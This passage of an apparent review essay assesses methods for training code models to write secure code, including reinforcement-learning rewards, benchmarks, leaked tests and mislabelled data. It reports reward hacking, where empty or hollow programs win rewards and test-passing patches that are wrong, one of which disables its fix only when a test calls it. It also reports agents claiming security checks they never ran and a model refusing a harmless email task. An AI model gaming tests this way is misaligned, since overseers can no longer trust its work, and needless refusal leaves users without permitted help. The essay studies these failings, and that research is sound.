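Developers may reply that they want the model to obey. They know things about their systems that a model can't see, they are responsible for the code, and an assistant that disputes every shell call would soon become useless.

Too much caution, though, makes a model less useful. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) wrote 84 requests for C and C++ programs, based on known types of weakness. One asks for a program that reads a password and then clears it from memory, which is good practice. A model that declined because the request mentions a password would protect nobody and leave the user without a useful program.

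The argument for obeying the user is convincing for the teaching demo, where the user knows about the flaw and wants it. It is much weaker when the user has a mistaken belief, because that user wants a safe website and has only chosen the wrong way to get one. It doesn't apply to the planted comment, which a stranger wrote.

A good response depends on what the user knows and who would be harmed:

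- For the teaching demo, the model should comply and add a short comment marking the code as deliberately vulnerable.
- For the mistaken belief, it should write the list version of the handler and explain in a sentence why short usernames don't make `shell=True` safe. If the user understands the risk and still has a reason to use the shell, the model can comply with a warning, at least where nobody else would be exposed.
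- For the false assurance, it should report the flaw and ask what the security team's review covered.
- For the planted comment, it should finish the file safely and tell the user about the instruction. If the comment might be the developer's own, the model should ask.

A model rarely needs to decline, since a safe version usually does everything the user needs. Declining makes sense when the insecure program would endanger other people and no safe version would meet the request. Asking a question also delays the user, so it is worthwhile only if the answer would change the code. The list version of the handler takes no more work than the shell version, so the model doesn't need to ask before writing it.

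A security rate doesn't distinguish between these responses. It counts the teacher's handler as a failure and doesn't measure whether the model gave a warning. It could also make a hardened model look less sycophantic than it is. SafeCoder's training penalises flawed code whatever the reason for writing it, so a SafeCoder model might give the mistaken user the list version without correcting their belief. It might also give the list version to the teacher, who needed the flawed one.

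## Do reinforcement learning and reasoning remove the failings?

The newer hardening methods usually raise the share of programs that are both secure and working, whereas the older trained methods often lowered it. There is little evidence that the newer methods remove hallucination, sycophancy or shortcut learning, mainly because their developers rarely tested for these failings. Reinforcement learning also adds a risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

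### How an empty function can win

SVEN and SafeCoder learned from programs that already existed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs during training and a reward scores them. SecCoderX and PurpCode, two of the newer methods, both use a version called GRPO. The model writes several programs for the same task, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage:

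$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for program $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the programs for that task.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that with a simple pass-or-fail reward, models learn that writing no code always counts as secure. Suppose the reward is 2 if a checker finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. If the model's real attempts at the username handler are secure 60% of the time, they earn 1.2 on average. An empty function earns 2 every time, so training favours it.

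PurpCode gives secure code a reward of 1, insecure code 0, and a refusal without code 0.8. Refusals earn some reward because a model should decline malicious requests. But under these rewards alone, refusing is the better choice whenever the model has less than an 80% chance of writing secure code. PurpCode's other training tasks counter this incentive by rewarding working programs and useful answers to harmless questions. This seems to have been enough, because the 14-billion-parameter version answered more harmless requests after training than before.

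SecCoderX, which Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, introduced in February 2026, penalises empty code directly. Its reward compares each program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

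The format term $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the code is correctly marked off from the surrounding text. The security term $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if a vulnerability detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, measures how much of the original's syntactic structure remains, ignoring names, on a scale from 0 to 1.

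This example uses the seven-line username handler, including its imports and setup, and assumes the detector classifies every version correctly. The hollow version keeps all seven lines but returns an empty string instead of running a command. The similarity scores for the hollow and repaired versions are invented.

| Version | $r_{\text{vul}}$ | $r_{\text{len}}$ | $r_{\text{ast}}$ | Total reward | Advantage |
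|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Empty program | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1.49 |
| Hollow handler | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 7.2 | +0.87 |
| Repaired handler | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 | +0.96 |

The added terms give the empty program the lowest reward of the four. But the hollow handler earns almost as much as the repair, because calculating the reward doesn't involve running the program. Even with no structural similarity, a useless program of the right length would earn 6, three times the reward of the working but insecure original. Wu, Du and colleagues chose these indirect measures because writing good tests for about 24,000 training tasks would have been too expensive.

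Removing the length term from the training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B raised the functionality score by 0.8 points and lowered the security rate by 5.7, so their experiments don't show that this term kept the code working. Removing the structural term lowered functionality by 5.6 points, as expected, but the combined score for security and function still rose slightly.

### Results for security and function together

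SecCoderX needs tasks and a detector, and it gets both from existing collections of vulnerable code:

1. A language model reads a flawed function, imagines software projects that might contain it, and writes programming tasks likely to lead to the same flaw.
2. Another model, Qwen3-8B, learns to detect vulnerabilities, first from worked explanations by GPT-4.1 and then by reinforcement learning on labelled examples.
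3. The model to be hardened writes ten programs for each task. The detector is told which CWE to look for, and GRPO updates the model from the resulting rewards.

On the SVEN data, the detector caught 84% of flawed functions, but only 58% of the functions it flagged were flawed. If flawed and fixed functions were equally common, it wrongly flagged about 61% of the fixed ones. A model trained against it may partly learn to write code that this detector accepts rather than secure code.

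Wu, Du and colleagues measured an "effective safety rate", which scores a program zero if it has a flaw and otherwise by the share of its functionality that works. Unit tests determine this share for the CWEval tasks, while another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates it for CyberSecEval, a larger set of security-related requests.

| Effective safety rate | Base model | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|
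| CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | 19.0% | 15.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CWEval | 30.4% | 16.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CWEval | 32.9% | 16.0% | 34.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, CyberSecEval | 21.0% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CyberSecEval | 26.5% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CyberSecEval | 32.0% | 24.3% | 37.3% |

SecCoderX did better than SafeCoder in every case, and SafeCoder always did worse than the base model. But the improvement of about 10% claimed in the abstract is relative, and amounts to between 2.0 and 3.5 points averaged over the two benchmarks. On CWEval, which uses tests to check whether the code works, one model got slightly worse and another gained only 1.4 points.

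PurpCode trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model receives a task with the relevant security rules, writes an analysis and a solution, and is then fine-tuned on the answers that pass automatic checks. For example, a request to load a YAML file should prompt it to recall that `yaml.safe_load` is safer than `yaml.load`. The second stage is reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks. Amazon's CodeGuru analyser scores the solutions to security tasks, and tests score the solutions to a separate set of ordinary programming problems, so no single task rewards both security and correctness.

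The results for Qwen2.5-14B show the effect of this separation. PurpCode raised the model's security rate on CodeLMSec, a set of prompts scored by CodeQL, from 39.6% to 98.4%. On the Python part of CWEval, which checks security and function together, the score rose only from 48% to 52%. That gain is probably a single program, since all the scores on that part are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 tasks. Still, PurpCode did much better than SafeCoder, which lowered the same model's CWEval score to 20%.

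### Tests as part of the reward

An empty function fails its tests, so the obvious remedy is to run tests during training. Sijwali and Saha (2026) did this in *SecureCodeRL*, weighting the reward 60% for function and 40% for security, and Bandit's warnings lowered the security part. Their base model passed so few tests that it would have learned almost nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. They therefore gave a functional score of 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for a program that runs and 0.6 for one that prints something. The remaining 0.4 depended on the share of tests passed.

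Partial credit can also reward the wrong program. A program that runs, prints nothing and triggers no warnings gets a reward of $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64$, while one that passes every test but has the worst possible security score gets only 0.60, so deleting the risky code would still raise the reward.

The published results are too limited to show whether reinforcement learning removes the failings. Sijwali and Saha trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on competition problems and tested each version on 20 prompts. Their best version wrote valid Python for 60% of the prompts, compared with 45% for the model before reinforcement learning, but its code passed at least one test for only one prompt. The security scanner Bandit flagged nothing in any version's code, so the experiment cannot show whether training improved security.

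A model can write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. An attacking model received the bug report, the tests and the start of the correct fix, and tried to write a patch that would do this. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, patches that behaved differently from the correct fix passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%. One patch turned off the fix only when it detected a call from a particular test.

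These rates come from a model that was asked to cheat, and a patch that behaves differently from the correct fix isn't always wrong. For Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of the tasks had an accepted patch that behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. The tasks were the first 50 in the set, minus one that didn't run, and came from only two projects.

Rajan's check of real training data is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, fine-tuned it on earlier agents' work, keeping only patches that passed the tests. Of 873 such patches that differed from the correct fix, model reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong. One removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a login service, so the agent was trained on a vulnerability because the patch passed the tests. No person confirmed the reviewers' labels, and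 Rajan doesn't claim that such examples made the trained agent worse.

### Learning to consider security unprompted

*SecPI*, from April 2026, fine-tunes reasoning models on worked examples instead of using rewards. Its developers used a language model to search a large collection of ordinary Python problems for those in which a vulnerability might plausibly occur, and it selected 1,327. DeepSeek R1 then solved each one under detailed instructions to list possible CWEs, draft a program, check it against the list and revise it. The developers removed these instructions and fine-tuned other reasoning models on the bare task followed by R1's reasoning and solution. The trained model should reason about security without being told to. Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $100.

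In one example, QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, was given the task of greeting a user by name on a web page. It inserted the name without escaping it. When prompted to write secure code, it only trimmed spaces from the name. After SecPI training, it identified the risk of cross-site scripting and escaped the name.

The next table shows results before and after training. The "works" column is the secure-and-working rate divided by the share of working programs that were secure, a figure the paper doesn't report. For BaxBench, "before" means a model that had already been trained on the benchmark's unusual format.

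| | CWEval: works | CWEval: secure and works | BaxBench: secure and works | LiveCodeBench: works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 84% → 71% | 48.2% → 62.2% | 18.4% → 22.0% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 74% → 63% | 46.9% → 54.1% | 15.7% → 17.3% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 55% → 49% | 29.6% → 37.1% | 7.3% → 9.3% | 52.0% → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 67% → 62% | 40.8% → 49.2% | 8.1% → 10.1% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

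Every model improved on both joint scores, which is better than any of the older methods managed in independent tests. But the trade-off between security and function remains. On CWEval, all four models scored 5 to 13 points lower on writing working programs after training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unrelated to security, two models improved slightly and two lost about 7 points.

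SecPI seems to teach a general habit more than fixes for particular flaws. The training problems were all in Python, but the joint scores also rose on CWEval tasks in other languages. Training QwQ on problems with no security relevance raised its score by 7.6 points, about half the full gain. The developers also report gains from training it only on injection flaws and testing it on memory flaws, and from the reverse. The size of those gains is uncertain because the table lists more programs as both secure and working than is possible given its other figures.

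A model's reasoning about security can be superficial. After training, all of QwQ's reasoning traces on CWEval contained at least one general security term, up from 45.5%. Terms for the specific weakness being tested appeared in only about half of them, up from 14.5%. Keyword counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the model often reasons about security without identifying the relevant weakness.

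*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) proposes BRACE, which, like *SecPI*, has a model list risks before it writes code, but does so without training. Identifying the relevant risks matters a great deal. In one comparison on Python code, 90.8% of programs were safe with BRACE's warnings and 40.1% with warnings about randomly chosen weaknesses. On BaxBench, BRACE improved the balance of security and function, with a modest loss of function.

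### Whole applications and repositories

Secure code generation methods would be unnecessary if general models were secure enough by themselves. General models are getting close on short tasks. In the SPLASH tests, only 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure. But general models do much worse on larger projects.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models as coding agents on 450 tasks in seven languages. Each of 150 real vulnerabilities was used for three tasks, in which the agent had to fill in the affected functions, write the affected files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it withstood attacks.

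Between 73.6% and 91.3% of each agent's solutions worked, but far fewer were also secure. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 25.1% of its solutions both working and secure. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions were insecure, nine times its rate on the SPLASH tasks. The best model avoided only 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three versions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

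The benchmark is deliberately hard. Every task comes from code where real programmers made a mistake, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects. Some of these researchers also work on Qwen, one of the models tested. Qwen helped write the tasks and tests, but it finished in the middle of the group.

Some failures also depend on requirements that nobody stated. The agents prevented a program from revealing data it should withhold in only 0.7% of cases, and from fetching internal addresses chosen by an attacker in only 2.4%. But they avoided memory errors, which seldom depend on company policy, in only 34% of cases. They avoided command injection in about a third of cases, by passing arguments as a list, as in the repaired username handler.

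The share of code that was both secure and working stayed level or rose as agents had to write more of the project. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that when an agent fills a small gap, the surrounding code leads it to recreate the original flaw, while an agent that designs the whole module can choose a safer structure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests the effect of surrounding code directly by keeping the task the same and changing only that code.

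Security experts who read 120 failed attempts found signs of the shortcut problem in these unhardened models. GLM-5.3 declared security checks that it never called, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote validation code that checked nothing, much like the handler that calls `shlex.quote` and discards the result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. More effort didn't necessarily make the code secure. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own for an import feature that passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. The feature loaded YAML files in a way that let an attacker create arbitrary objects.

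### What a security reminder costs

Reminding a model to write secure code is the easiest hardening method, and Wu, Ge and colleagues found that it still helps strong models. Their reminder was a single sentence, added to every task, that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| | Works | Works, with reminder | Secure and works | Secure and works, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
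| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

With the reminder, three of the four models improved greatly and lost almost no functionality. Hardening is therefore still necessary for stronger models, but even with the reminder, most of their solutions were insecure or broken. Compliance with the unstated policies about private data and internal addresses barely improved.

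Earlier tests found larger drops in performance. *SecPI* reports that security prompts lowered LiveCodeBench scores by 4.1 percentage points for o4-mini and 6.2 for o3, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, though its full results imply a drop of 7.1 for o3. LiveCodeBench has no security requirements, so the prompts could only distract the models. The models also had only one attempt at each problem, while the coding agents could build and run their programs before submitting them.

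Specific security requirements can break more applications than a general reminder does. In a BaxBench test in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a model built 28 web applications, of which 26 worked and 17 were also secure. When the prompt included the relevant security requirements, only 21 worked and 18 were also secure. The requirements reduced the number of working but insecure applications by six, but five more applications didn't work, which offset most of that gain.

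*SecPI* argues that training preserves function better than prompting does, but the results for QwQ, its best-performing model, show the opposite. A detailed security prompt raised QwQ's CWEval score to 60.7%, nearly the 62.2% it reached after training. The prompt left its LiveCodeBench score unchanged, whereas training lowered it by 6.8 points. The main advantage of training is that the user doesn't have to remember to include the prompt.

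### Which failings did the developers test for?

None of the four methods' main evaluations targeted the three failings directly, but two of them included related tests.

| | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Shortcut learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCoderX | No | No | No |
| SecureCodeRL | No | No | No |
| PurpCode | No | Partly: requests for insecure code | Partly: other programming languages |
| SecPI | No | No | Partly: other languages and new weaknesses |

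Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 conversations in which university teams had tried to make an earlier PurpCode model misbehave. On those about insecure code, PurpCode training raised the security rate of the base model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 47.9% to 79.3%. This shows that hardening can make a model less likely to follow insecure instructions. But the attackers knew the code was insecure, so the test didn't measure whether the model defers to a user who sincerely believes the code is safe.

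PurpCode can also resist unhelpfully. When a user asked for a function to send an email and said not to consider security, it refused to write anything, even a secure version.

SecPI's results on other languages and new weaknesses are stronger evidence of general learning than SVEN's uneven gains. But a preference for cautious-looking code could also explain them, since the developers didn't test pairs in which the safer program looks more dangerous. They also didn't reword the comments, so it is unknown whether a model that reasons about security unprompted would still do so when the comments include advice against it.

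The evidence on hallucination is only suggestive. In SecPI, QwQ's secure-and-working rate on CWEval fell by 2.3 points after training on competition problems unrelated to security. The paper suggests that most of the security concerns in that training data were probably hallucinated, because the teacher model had been told to look for weaknesses where there were none. A model trained to look for weaknesses in every task could develop the same fault and add protections against imaginary dangers.

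## Do leaked tests, synthetic data and small models distort the evidence?

Leaked tests, synthetic data and small models probably distort some of the results on hardening, but most of these concerns are unconfirmed, and the errors don't all make hardening look better than it is. Test problems that appeared in the training data tend to raise the scores of both the base model and the hardened model. Wrong labels in the training data inflate the measured gain mainly when the test has the same errors. Testing on a weak model can exaggerate both the benefit of hardening and the damage it does.

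In their position paper, Tessa and colleagues raise four concerns, about leakage, poisoning, synthetic data and small models, but do not measure any of them. All four come from *Chasing Shadows*, a 2025 review by Evertz, Risse and colleagues of how security researchers use language models.

### How common the pitfalls are

Fifteen researchers reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, published at eight leading conferences on security and software engineering. Two of them read each paper and looked for nine pitfalls. The table's counts include every paper in which they judged a pitfall present, partly present or likely present.

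| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data collected from the internet | 20 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage | Test data gets into the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Model collapse | A model trains on data that models wrote | 10 | 0 |
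| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, which sees only part of it | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The researchers use one fixed or vague prompt | 23 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The researchers extend findings to models they didn't test | 34 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact version of the model | 62 | 0 |

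Every paper had at least one pitfall, but papers were counted for running a risk, whether or not their results were wrong. The reviewers recorded model collapse whenever model-written data had influenced a model's weights, even if nothing got worse. Of the 47 papers counted for leakage, they judged leakage only likely in 27, typically because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. The reviewers also agreed least about leakage and the surrogate fallacy, which scored 0.28 and 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

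Evertz and colleagues conclude that papers on secure code generation tend to avoid the pitfalls, but there is little evidence for this. The group has only five papers. They checked each for nine pitfalls and marked eight of the 45 judgements "present", while the average rate across all 72 papers would have given about nine. None of the four papers they cite for the group proposes a hardening method. Those papers cover watermarks, code analysis, a user study of coding assistants, and tidying up decompiled programs. PromSec is in a different group.

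### Leaked tests

SecurityEval's 130 tasks are based on example code from MITRE's public CWE pages, and Fu and colleagues adapted some of their own tasks from SecurityEval. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai and colleagues chose not to use SecurityEval partly because models may have trained on those pages. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not test it.

How leakage affects a measured gain depends on which model saw the tests. Let $\lambda$ be the share of test tasks that leaked, $b$ and $h$ the secure-and-working rates of the base and hardened models on new tasks, and $b_L$ and $h_L$ their rates on leaked ones. Then

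$$\text{measured gain} = (1-\lambda)(h - b) + \lambda(h_L - b_L)$$

Suppose that 20% of the tasks leaked and that hardening raises the rate on new tasks from 50% to 80%. If the leak was in the pretraining data, both models may reproduce a good answer to every leaked task, in which case the base model scores 60% and the hardened model 84%. Both scores are too high, but the gain shrinks from 30 points to 24 because hardening can't improve answers that are already right. The leak leaves the gain unchanged only if hardening helps as much on leaked tasks as on new ones. If the leak was in the hardening data, the base model stays at 50% while the hardened model reaches 84%, so the gain grows to 34 points.

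A model can also remember a flawed answer. CWE pages show vulnerable code as well as ways to avoid it, and the frontier agents that Wu, Ge and colleagues tested sometimes reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability. Leakage could affect the rewording tests too. If a model remembers the answer to the original prompt, a new wording may stop it from recalling that answer, and the lower score would look like evidence that the model relies on a shortcut. Tessa and colleagues used CodeSecEval in their audit, and they list it among the benchmarks that may have leaked.

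Prompts can also leak the answer. *Toward Secure Code Generation*, which introduces CodeSecEval, criticizes some earlier benchmarks for including hints about how to prevent the flaw. A model can then score well by following the hint, and if the base model already does so, hardening may have little left to improve.

Evertz and colleagues measured how leaked tests affect vulnerability detection. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small coding model, on three datasets and added increasing shares of the test set to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms. The score kept rising almost in proportion to the share leaked. A leak in the hardening data inflates the measured gain in the same way.

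They found no sign of the other kind. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. No model completed any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. This is reassuring about PrimeVul, but a model can benefit from examples it can't reproduce, and the result doesn't apply to SecurityEval.

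Among the hardening methods, *HexaCoder*, by Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), gives the clearest reason to suspect that test material leaked into training. They took their flawed training programs from the same earlier project that produced CodeLMSec, one of their two security tests. They removed any program that shared a function name with a test prompt or contained more than 75% of its tokens, but less similar programs could remain. If this overlap inflated HexaCoder's results, its advantage should be larger on CodeLMSec than on the other test, an older set of scenarios by Pearce and colleagues. The next table shows how much each method reduced the number of programs in which CodeQL found a flaw.

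| Fall in flagged programs | SVEN, CodeLMSec | SVEN, Pearce | HexaCoder, CodeLMSec | HexaCoder, Pearce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 7% | 26% | 70% | 70% |
| CodeGen-2B | 19% | 36% | 86% | 74% |
| InCoder-6B | 3% | 27% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | | | 78% | 67% |

HexaCoder did better on CodeLMSec with two models, about equally well with one and slightly worse with another, so leakage can't explain most of its gain. SVEN did better on the Pearce scenarios every time. Its developers had tested it on scenarios from that set, which suggests that developers' choice of test can make a method look better even if no answers leak. The prompts can differ while the types of flaw stay the same. *SecCoder* (2024) reports that its training data, from He and Vechev, and its test data share CWEs but not code.

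### Wrong labels and planted flaws

According to *SoK*, the 2026 survey by Patir and colleagues, the main question for training methods is where the training signal comes from. The signal is usually a label marking one program as secure and another as flawed, and the label can be wrong by accident or because someone planted a bad example.

Poisoning of the hardening data is only a suspicion so far. SVEN and SafeCoder learned from code on GitHub, where anyone can publish, but neither Tessa and colleagues nor Evertz and colleagues report a case of it. The way the data was selected also makes an attack harder. He and Vechev checked SVEN's pairs by hand, and SafeCoder reuses those pairs. He and colleagues collected the smaller part of SafeCoder's data automatically. To plant an example there, an attacker would have to publish a fix that removes a flaw CodeQL can detect but contains another that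 it misses.

Accidental labelling errors are better documented. SVEN did worse when He and Vechev trained it on their uncurated data, which included mislabelled fixes. This is the best evidence that label quality matters for hardening, and it means bad labels can make a method look worse than it is.

Scanners can miss vulnerable code. Tessa and colleagues describe a program written by SVEN that loads an untrusted login token with the unsafe `cPickle` module (CWE-502). Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the program, but CodeQL passed it. Tessa and colleagues say CodeQL failed to track the attacker's data because the call was inside a `try` block. HexaCoder's dataset contains 228 repairs for CWE-502, all counted as secure because CodeQL found nothing. A "repair" that only moved the dangerous call into a `try` block might have passed too, though nobody has reported finding one.

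Such errors inflate the measured gain when the same scanner also grades the results. Suppose that 40 of a base model's 100 programs are flawed and the scanner detects 30 of them. After hardening, it detects only 10, so the measured gain is 20 programs. If the scanner still misses 10 flawed programs, the real gain is also 20. But if the model has learned to replace some detectable flaws with ones the scanner misses, and it now misses 18 flawed programs, the real gain is only 12, which an independent test would reveal.

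Newer methods use more sources for their labels. Secure-Instruct (Li, 2025) has a model write the training examples, then filters them with two scanners, SonarQube and CodeQL. Using two scanners helps only where they miss different flaws. SecCoderX (Wu et al.) merges several vulnerability datasets to train the detector that supplies its reward. A larger dataset can average out random errors, but not errors that the sources share, such as labels on functions that nobody can judge without the surrounding code.

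### Training on code that models wrote

When models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, their mistakes can accumulate and their answers can become less varied. Researchers call this model collapse. Evertz and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small coding model. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Python samples, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and continued for ten generations. They then measured the perplexity of each generation's programs under the first fine-tuned model:

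$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Both the average perplexity and its spread rose over the generations, so the programs became less predictable to the first model. But Evertz and colleagues didn't test whether the later programs worked or were secure.

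Hardening methods rarely train in such a loop. For HexaCoder, GPT-4 repaired flawed programs once, CodeQL accepted 1,776 of the 2,042 repairs, and other models were trained on those. Collapse over many generations is therefore unlikely. The repairs themselves may be bad, which is a more immediate concern. Hajipour and colleagues excluded empty programs but acknowledge that they can't guarantee a repaired program does the same job as the original.

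One of their examples shows how a repair can change what the code does. The original C function reads a number and returns twice its value, or 0 if the input isn't a number. Doubling a large number can cause an overflow. GPT-4 added checks for overflow and invalid input, and both shut down the whole program when they fail. That may be acceptable in a small tool, but on a server any visitor could stop the service by typing a letter. A model trained on many such repairs could learn to write code that exits instead of handling errors, and its security rate wouldn't reflect this.

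The synthetic data did no obvious harm in the published results. On HumanEval, the share of problems solved within ten attempts fell by up to 1.5 points for two of HexaCoder's four models and rose by up to 1.7 points for the other two. Training on the synthetic data also led to fewer flagged programs than using SVEN's human-written fixes. With ordinary generation, CodeGen-350M wrote 281 flagged Python programs before hardening, 258 with SVEN and 174 after training on HexaCoder's data. The 70% in the earlier table also includes a separate step in which the model adds libraries before writing the code. However, Hajipour and colleagues didn't test whether the programs written for the security tasks worked, and bad repairs should matter most on those tasks.

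### From small models to large ones

Tessa and colleagues warn that researchers test hardening on models such as CodeGen-350M and CodeLlama-7B and implicitly extend the results to systems such as GPT-4 and Claude. Those results could overstate the benefit of hardening, because a large model may already avoid the flaws that a method removes from a small one. They could also overstate the damage, because a large model may be better at finding another way to complete a task when hardening rules out the usual one.

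Testing PromSec only on a weaker model would have overstated both its benefit and its harm for a stronger one. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, PromSec raised the share of BigCodeBench programs that passed Bandit by about 9 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but slightly lowered it for the stronger GPT-4o. It also cut the share of programs that were both secure and working by 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by only about 6% for GPT-4o.

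There is little evidence on how model size affects trained methods. The only two models from the same family in HexaCoder's table are CodeGen-350M and CodeGen-2B, and the method helped the larger one more on both tests. Across all four models in the table, the gain doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, but differences in their training could hide a trend.

A model's version and the precision of its stored weights can matter as well as its size. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and attacked them with prompts meant to extract it. CodeLlama-7B revealed the key in about 14% of attempts when its weights were stored with 8 bits each, and in about 70% with 2 bits. Two dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. These were not coding tasks, but they show that models with the same name can behave very differently. If researchers take the base model's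 score from an older paper but harden a newer version, part of the measured gain may come from the update.

Researchers outside the large companies have good reason to use small open models, because SVEN and SafeCoder require access to a model's weights and constrained decoding requires control over how the model picks its tokens. Dai and colleagues chose smaller and older models to match the original studies. This is the right choice for checking a published claim, because a failure on a new model could be due to the model.

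Independent researchers could run many of the missing tests on open models much larger than seven billion parameters. SecPI trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and training one with 32 billion cost less than $100. For closed models such as GPT and Claude, only the companies that own the weights can compare a model before and after training it to write secure code.

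## What experiment would settle the question?

The missing experiment would give one model the same tasks before and after hardening and count each failing in both versions. It also needs a third version of the model, fine-tuned on ordinary code, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. About 300 tasks with executable tests would probably be enough for failings that occur in 10% or more of outputs, and a university group could afford an experiment of that size. The closest existing work, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, compared base and hardened models on the same tasks but counted only vulnerabilities and broken code.

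### Three models and three wordings

The control model matters because some weaknesses can become more common after security training. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 safe, working programs covering five weaknesses. On new tasks, CodeQL flagged fewer programs for three of the weaknesses but more for the other two. Flagged programs rose from 28 to 36 out of 51 for cross-site scripting, and from 3 to 10 out of 51 for faulty certificate checks. Without a control, we can't tell whether the security examples caused these changes or whether any fine-tuning would have.

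The control should match the hardened model in the number and length of its examples, its training settings and its share of ordinary instructions. SafeCoder also penalises flawed programs, so its control needs pairs too, such as code before and after a programmer tidied it. Each tuned version should be trained five times with different random seeds, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. Methods without training also need controls. For a security reminder, the control is an equally long reminder about readability.

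Each model then receives every task in three wordings. For the username handler, the neutral prompt contains only the request for the user's details. The perturbed prompt adds "no need to check the username", and a placebo adds "no need to check the colour theme". A model can follow the perturbed comment and still write a secure program by passing the username in a list, so following the comment doesn't fully explain an insecure answer.

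The placebo is necessary because almost any edit can change the code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tested small random changes to CWEval prompts on three open coding models. When "otherwise," became "otherwiseV", DeepSeek-Coder-33B left out the check that keeps an archive's files inside the destination folder. The models gave nearly identical results when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. The experiment must also keep everything outside the added comment the same, which the test by Munir and colleagues did not do.

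Executable tests should score both function and security. Before the study starts, each task needs a flawed and a repaired reference program. Both must pass the functional tests, but only the repaired one may pass the security test. The prompt must state every requirement that the tests enforce.

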